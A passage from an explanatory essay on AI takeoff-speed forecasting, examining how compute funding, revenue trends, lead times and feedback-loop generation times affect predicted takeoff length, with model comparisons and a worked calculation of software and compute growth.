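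The older businesses can no longer pay for all of it either. Epoch AI found that the five companies' capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and the cash from their operations by only 23%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. According to Advisor Perspectives (2026), it had done so by the second quarter. All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime, but they now need outside money to keep increasing their spending. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon has sold bonds.

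A takeoff model could check each year whether the AI company's revenue and the money investors would add cover the cost of compute, and reduce purchases if they don't. The AI Futures Model takes compute from an outside schedule and has no such check. A check that counted only revenue would have cut OpenAI's planned 2026 compute spending by roughly a fifth or more, while one that also counted investors' money would have cut nothing.

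The need for outside funding would limit compute growth more if revenue stopped growing. Suppose OpenAI triples its spending on compute from $50 billion in 2026 to $150 billion in 2027, but its revenue levels off at $50 billion. Investors would then have to provide at least $100 billion in one year, more than Alphabet raised. They might do so once if they expected much better AI soon, but tripling spending again in 2028 would require $400 billion from them. If revenue tripled too, the company would need much less from investors.

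Even then, a shortage of money would take time to reduce the supply of chips. The company would keep the chips it had, and constant spending would keep adding to the stock for years because each new generation is cheaper for the same performance. A funding check would therefore make little difference to a one-year takeoff, unless the money ran out before the takeoff began. In a ten-year takeoff, the check could greatly slow compute growth. It could also speed up growth if the model let a company with very high revenue spend more than the schedule allows.

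### Revenue extrapolation

Some forecasters estimate when AI will transform the economy by extending the trend in AI companies' revenue until it is comparable to world output. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project started from about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. In August 2026, You and Bye did a similar calculation. OpenAI and Anthropic by then had combined revenue of about $105 billion a year, which would match current world output in about six years if it tripled annually.

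So far revenue has grown faster than the first trend. At 4.1-fold a year, $20 billion in December 2025 would have grown to only about $51 billion by August, half of what the two companies were earning. You and Bye use their calculation to show that within about six years either revenue growth has to slow or AI will have changed the economy dramatically. They do not consider it a reasonable forecast.

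Revenue growth has slowed after earlier surges. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, then about threefold in 2024. The rapid growth of 2026 began when coding agents became good enough for much more work, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Growth may slow again once most programmers use these agents, unless better AI opens up other kinds of work. You and Bye distinguish growth from better models, which can continue as long as models improve, from growth due to more people adopting existing models, which usually slows after a few years. Revenue figures alone don't show how much growth comes from each.

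The supply of compute is another constraint. If revenue triples each year while compute grows 2.6-fold, companies have to earn more from each unit of compute or move compute from research to serving customers. Moving it would slow the research that is supposed to produce better AI. The faster growth in capacity for running agents eases this conflict while it lasts.

Revenue can understate or overstate how far takeoff has progressed. Companies capture only part of the value their AI creates. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them. A company that keeps its best AI for its own research, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, could also be far into takeoff while its revenue looked ordinary. But revenue can rise quickly through adoption without AI getting much better at research. The AI Futures Project gives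 some weight to extrapolating revenue but prefers to extrapolate capabilities, partly because nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AI that matches humans at most work.

### Longer projects and slower growth

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in AI companies' compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. Few investors will pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, since nobody can be sure it would pay off. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Investors are more likely to fund a tenfold increase, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide whether to fund another, and they wait longer for those results as projects grow.

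Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, although the same article gives a figure of eight months elsewhere. At the time, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and this amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it until about 2035.

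A constant lead time delays growth without slowing it. If orders triple every year and each takes two years to fill, deliveries also triple every year, two years later. Growth slows only if lead times keep getting longer. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 2.1 years. If lead times lengthen by a year during that increase, it takes 3.1 years, and growth falls to about 2.1-fold a year. At this rate, an increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion adds a little under two years of lead time. The delay in Epoch AI's forecast is longer, about five years, because delays accumulate from one round of investment to the next.

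The leading companies have not slowed down yet. OpenAI's spending on compute is on course to triple in 2026, and Anthropic's is growing even faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. World computing capacity is growing more slowly than before, as the argument implies, but the sales figures don't show that lead times are the cause.

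Growth was faster partly because the hyperscalers kept raising their spending before AI had earned back the previous round of investment. The leading AI companies also rented chips that others were already using. The longest delays, those from building new chip factories, remain untested because by Epoch AI's figures factories become the main constraint only when a single company invests around $300 billion in compute.

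Epoch AI calculates that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, quadrupling their compute every year would require global AI capital spending to more than double annually. That spending could be $1 trillion in 2027, and three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion by 2030, or roughly 7% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI started to speed up economic growth dramatically. The economic loop would then have to operate across the whole economy and fund new factories years before they produced anything.

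### Why a slow loop cannot reach a singularity

The growth models treat feedback as continuous, so that each small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. A real loop has to finish a trip before it delivers anything. Ord calls the length of one trip the generation time, by analogy with population growth. If T₁ is the length of the first trip, T₂ the length of the second and so on, then

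time needed for n trips = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

Each trip adds a finite improvement, so growth can reach infinity only after infinitely many trips. For this to happen by a finite date, the improvements have to add up without limit while the total time for all the trips stays finite. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero fast enough. Infinitely many trips fit into two years if they take one year, half a year, a quarter and so on, halving each time, but if they take one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit even though the generation time still shrinks towards zero.

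If each trip around the loop has a minimum length, larger gains per trip cannot produce a singularity. Suppose every trip takes a year, and the first doubles capability, the second multiplies it by four and the third by 16. Growth gets faster every year, but capability is still finite on any given date. In continuous equations, growth that keeps speeding up without reaching a singularity occurs only in rare borderline cases, but Ord shows that it becomes the normal result once trips have a minimum length.

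The feedback loops in AI development differ in length. Ord estimates that an agent can improve the software tools around it in seconds, while developing a better way to train models takes months. Developing a successor to EUV lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, would take decades. Very short loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts improve too.

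Suppose that the first trip round the chip production loop takes four years, roughly the time needed for a new factory, and that AI makes each trip half as long as the one before. The first three trips then take seven years in total (four, two and one). If the halving continued forever, there would be a singularity after eight years. But suppose no trip can take less than six months, because workers or robots still have to build the factory, install the machines and make the chips. If each trip doubles the number of chips, growth after the first seven years is very fast but still exponential, with the stock growing fourfold a year, compared with 2.6-fold now.

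A one-year takeoff would be over long before the loop from AI revenue and investment to working chips completed its first cycle, no matter how likely that loop is to accelerate eventually. In the same year, a software loop limited mainly by three-month training runs could complete four cycles.

Ord's result rules out a mathematical singularity, which few forecasters expect, but a dangerously fast takeoff is still possible. If AI made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year even without further acceleration. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, which may be a better sign of a coming explosion than the size of each improvement.

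### Whether AI and robots could build faster

Lead times could fall if building methods change. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, whereas a data centre of that size typically takes about two years. Epoch AI lists other ways to save time, such as applying for permits before the funding arrives or spending far more at the start, as a government might in a crash programme. AI could also improve project design, and robots could do more of the construction.

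A new chip factory would take about nine months instead of four to five years if a company could speed it up as much as xAI sped up its data centre, Colossus. But a chip factory is much harder to build, and xAI filled Colossus with chips that other companies' factories could already make. A new factory also needs machines from ASML, so ASML and its suppliers would have to speed up production too. The slowest of these steps would determine how long the whole process took.

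Epoch AI expects that such measures will not shorten lead times enough to prevent a slowdown. But it calls the effects of AI and robotics very speculative and notes that there is little evidence on how much time extra money can save. Software-only AI could help first, by working on designs, permits and schedules and by directing human workers. Robots would help more, but companies must manufacture them in large numbers before using them to build factories, so robots are more likely to shorten later cycles of the loop than the first.

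## How predicted speed changes when compute growth is switched on or off

The models in the earlier sections predict takeoffs lasting from about a year to more than a decade, but they measure different intervals.

| Model | Start and end of takeoff | Treatment of compute | Loops included | Headline speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Superhuman coder to ASI | Fixed | Software | Median of about 1 year |
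| Davidson and Houlden | Full automation of AI research, with no end milestone | Fixed | Software | 60% chance of over 3 years' progress in under a year |
| AI Futures Model | Automated coder to ASI | Outside schedule | Software | 26% chance of under 1 year, 43% of under 3 |
| Davidson's 2023 model | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to 100% | Spending rule | Software, chip technology, economic | Median of 3 years |
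| GATE | AI able to do 10% of all tasks to 100% | Chosen by a planner | Chip technology, economic, a very weak software loop | About 9 to 15 years |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | AI doing all software research and 5% of other tasks, to a singularity | Constant share of output | Software, chip technology, economic | Within 6 years |

(The AI Futures Model figures use Lifland's parameters. GATE's range runs from full automation in 2034, the date the AI Futures Project gives for its median settings, to 2040, the later of Benzell's dates.)

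AI 2027 leaves out money and new chips and has one of the fastest takeoffs in the table, while GATE depends on both and has the slowest. More compute speeds up progress in all of these models, so this difference doesn't mean that investment slows takeoff. The rows also differ in where takeoff starts, where it ends and how strong the software loop is.

### Clean and confounded comparisons

A clean comparison requires running one model twice and changing only compute growth. If anything else changes, the comparison is confounded, and we can't tell how much of the difference in predicted speed comes from compute.

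Most published comparisons don't isolate the effect of compute growth because they change other things at the same time. The AI Futures Model, for instance, differs from AI 2027 in its software loop as well as its compute growth. *Takeoff speeds update*, a LessWrong post, reruns Davidson's 2023 model with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and makes one other change. Together, the two changes move full automation from 2040 to around 2030. The 12-fold figure includes better algorithms as well as larger training runs, so the result doesn't show how much the chips contributed.

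Davidson's own test in the *Takeoff speeds report* switches only automation on and off, so it isolates the effect of automation, not of compute growth.

### A worked example

The software equation allows a clean comparison. The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. Let software efficiency S and compute C both start at 1, and let software start out growing at a continuous rate of 5 a year:

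growth rate of software = 5 × S^(λ−β) × C^λ

This starting rate is about four and a half times the recent rate (threefold a year), which roughly matches the speed-up that AI 2027 forecasts from a superhuman coder. With β at 0.5, λ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give a return to research, r, of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. Speed is measured by how long effective compute, S × C, takes to rise 1,000-fold.

Take r = 0.8 with fixed compute. The growth rate is 5 × S^(−0.1), which means that S^0.1 rises by a constant 0.5 a year:

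S^0.1 = 1 + 0.5t

Since 1,000^0.1 is 1.995, t is 0.995/0.5, or 2.0 years.

Now let compute grow 3.3-fold a year, roughly the pace of the world's stock of AI chips from 2022 to 2025. C^0.4 then grows at a continuous rate of 0.478 a year, and adding up its effect on software gives

S^0.1 = 1 + 0.5 × (e^(0.478t) − 1)/0.478

After 1.125 years, S^0.1 is 1.745, so software is about 261 times as efficient. Multiplying this by the 3.83-fold growth in compute gives 1,000. The other cases are calculated the same way.

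| Return to research (r) | Years with fixed compute | Years with compute growing 3.3-fold a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Outside compute growth shortens takeoff most when the software loop is weak. It saves almost three years when r is 0.4 but less than four months when r is 1.2, because the company has more time to accumulate chips during a slow takeoff. By the end, the company has eight times its original compute when r is 0.4, but only 2.3 times when r is 1.2.

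New chips multiply effective compute directly, and they also run more AI researchers, who improve software faster. If the new chips did no research, the time for an r of 0.4 would still fall from 4.6 years to 2.0, which is most of the full reduction. For an r of 1.2, it would fall only from 1.0 years to 0.9. More than half of the reduction when r is 1.2 therefore comes from faster software research, and a forecaster who added hardware growth to a software-only result would miss this part.

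The pattern also holds when a higher β, rather than a lower λ, weakens the loop. If λ is 0.5 and β is 1.25, r is again 0.4, but ideas get harder to find much faster. Growing compute cuts the time from 47 years to 2.4. Compute growth also matters more when the target increase is larger. With r at 0.8, a millionfold increase takes 6.0 years with fixed compute and 2.3 with growing compute.

### When compute follows output

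So far compute has grown on a schedule that AI progress can't change. Suppose instead that more capable AI raises output, and that people spend part of the extra output on chips:

compute added each year = constant × (S × C)^η

The exponent η (eta) is the elasticity of new compute with respect to effective compute, meaning the percentage by which yearly compute additions rise when effective compute rises by 1%. If η is 0.3, doubling effective compute raises yearly additions by about 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

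To find when growth becomes hyperbolic, suppose effective compute grows at a steady rate g. Additions to the stock of compute then grow at η·g, and eventually so does the stock itself. Software can grow steadily only if S^β, which measures how hard new ideas are to find, keeps pace with the research effort (S × C)^λ. Software therefore grows at (λ/β)·g, which is r·g. Effective compute is the product of software and compute, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs:

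g = r·g + η·g

Steady growth is possible only if r + η is exactly 1. If the sum is larger, software and compute together grow faster than the effective compute that produced them. Growth accelerates, and the equations reach infinity at a finite date. If the sum is smaller, growth slows down. So for r and η both below 1,

growth is hyperbolic when r + η > 1

(If r or η is above 1, that loop is strong enough by itself.)

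A software loop with an r of 0.8 would fizzle out on fixed chips, but it becomes explosive if η is above 0.2. A loop with an r of 0.4 needs an η above 0.6. In the growth model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, each doubling of effective compute leads to about a third of a doubling of chips when AI does 5% of the tasks outside software research. By this rule, that would be enough to make the loop with an r of 0.8 explosive, but not the one with an r of 0.4.

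Suppose there is a one-year delay between earning money and switching on the chips it buys. In a one-year takeoff, every chip that arrives was ordered before takeoff began, so the economic loop has no effect on the speed, however large η is. In a ten-year takeoff, money that AI earns in the first nine years can still buy chips that arrive in time to affect the speed. The delay can lengthen takeoff by at most a year. That is a small part of a ten-year takeoff, but in a short one it could cancel all the time that new chips would have saved.

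In the worked example, if compute stays fixed for the first year and then grows 3.3-fold a year, the takeoff with an r of 0.4 takes 2.4 years instead of 1.7 and keeps about four-fifths of the benefit of growing compute. With an r of 0.8, it takes 1.6 years and keeps less than half. With an r of 1.2, it finishes in 1.0 years, just before the first new chips arrive, and keeps none. Holding compute fixed for a year is pessimistic, because chips from earlier orders would keep arriving. But one year is too short a delay if the extra chips need new manufacturing capacity, which takes about two years or more according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

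When r is below 1 but r + η is above 1, the delay also prevents growth from reaching infinity at a finite date. Growth still keeps accelerating, as in Ord's loops with a minimum length.

### Results from the models themselves

*Agreements Have a Clock*, a 2026 paper about verifying limits on AI development, contains a model simple enough to recalculate by hand. Compute doubles every six months on a schedule set outside the model, and quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. For the same compute, research also becomes ten times as fast between the arrival of an automated coder and the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months. The 18-month figure matches an AI Futures Project estimate cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), so it is probably not independent evidence about how long takeoff will last.

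But the model does show what happens without compute growth. Research capacity doubles every year, so 18 months of growing capacity do as much work as

12/ln 2 × (2^1.5 − 1) ≈ 32 months

at the starting level. Switching compute growth off therefore makes takeoff about 1.8 times as long. With the same equation, a takeoff that would last ten years on fixed compute lasts three years on growing compute, a ratio of 3.3. This agrees with the worked example, although the two share the assumption that research speed rises smoothly with compute.

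The AI Futures Model gives a larger effect. With Kokotajlo's parameters, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and ASI follows 1.33 years later. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the automated coder arrives in 2039 and takeoff lasts well over five years. The two runs differ only in compute growth, but the freeze begins long before takeoff, so the company enters takeoff with far fewer chips than in the first run and also gets no new ones. Freezing compute only once the automated coder arrived would probably have a smaller effect, and would be a better test of AI 2027's assumption.

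Another set of runs changes when takeoff starts. With one group of settings, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. It lasts about four years when any of several changes to the coding forecast delays its start to between 2038 and 2040. The most likely reason is that scheduled compute growth is slower by then, though some of the changes could also affect how quickly AI takes over coding.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a LessWrong post, uses a modified version of the same model to test the effect of the amount of compute instead of its growth. It compares a company whose compute freezes at the start of a stretch of takeoff with one whose compute falls to a tenth of that level and then freezes. In the model, takeoff is about six times slower with a tenth of the compute (80% interval 3.5 to 8). If the cut comes two years before the automated coder arrives, takeoff is about five times slower.

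The slowdown is less than tenfold because the company can make up for some of the missing chips with better software. If a tenth of the compute reduces research effort by a factor of f, the post's equations imply

slowdown = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

For example, if f is 4 and β is 1, takeoff is 6.3 times slower. If ideas hardly get harder to find (β near zero), the slowdown is about f. If they get harder extremely quickly, better software can't compensate and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten.

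In the AI Futures Project's newer model, a tenfold cut in compute makes takeoff six times slower, which implies that halving compute makes it about 1.7 times slower. The informal poll behind AI 2027 implies only 1.3 times, since researchers estimated that they would keep 40% of their speed with a tenth of the compute. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the poll covered research speed but not the slower training of new models. Still, compute is considerably more important to a fast takeoff in the newer model than in AI 2027.

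Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* holds compute for experiments constant. Letting compute grow would speed up an already fast takeoff only modestly. Compute growth supplies roughly half of ordinary AI progress, so including it would raise the progress made in one year from four years' worth to at least four and a half. The added compute would also speed up software research, which would raise the total further. When r has fallen to 0.5, for instance, each doubling of compute eventually brings one further doubling of software, and the total would be nearer five.

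Lifland and colleagues roughly correct for the missing hardware loops. Their corrections fit the same pattern, because they mainly make long takeoffs less likely.

### Where the example is too simple

The largest omission from the worked example is compute for experiments. Suppose that research effort depends half on the number of AI researchers and half on experiment compute, which better software doesn't increase. With an r of 1.2, the 1,000-fold rise then takes 3.0 years on fixed compute, up from 1.0 in the worked example, and 1.2 years if compute grows. Compute growth, which made little difference before, now makes the takeoff more than twice as fast, so whether experiments are a bottleneck matters more here than whether r is 0.8 or 1.2.

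The example also lets software improve without limit. In Davidson's 2023 model, r falls by a constant amount with every tenfold improvement and reaches zero at the physical limit. If r started at 1.2 and software could improve a millionfold in total, r would drop to 1 after the first tenfold improvement and to 0.6 after the third. Software progress on fixed chips would then stop accelerating early, and compute growth would matter more for the rest of the takeoff.

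The example also leaves out the time needed to train a model with each new algorithm. This training takes longer for a company with few chips, so the example's fixed-compute times are probably too short.

The equation also leaves out an effect that works in the other direction, since it counts better software as more AI researchers but not as smarter ones. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and regards it as a lower bound, because AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably choose the best mix of efficiency and intelligence gains. Smarter researchers might get much more out of each experiment, which would shorten the fixed-compute times and reduce the benefit of new chips.
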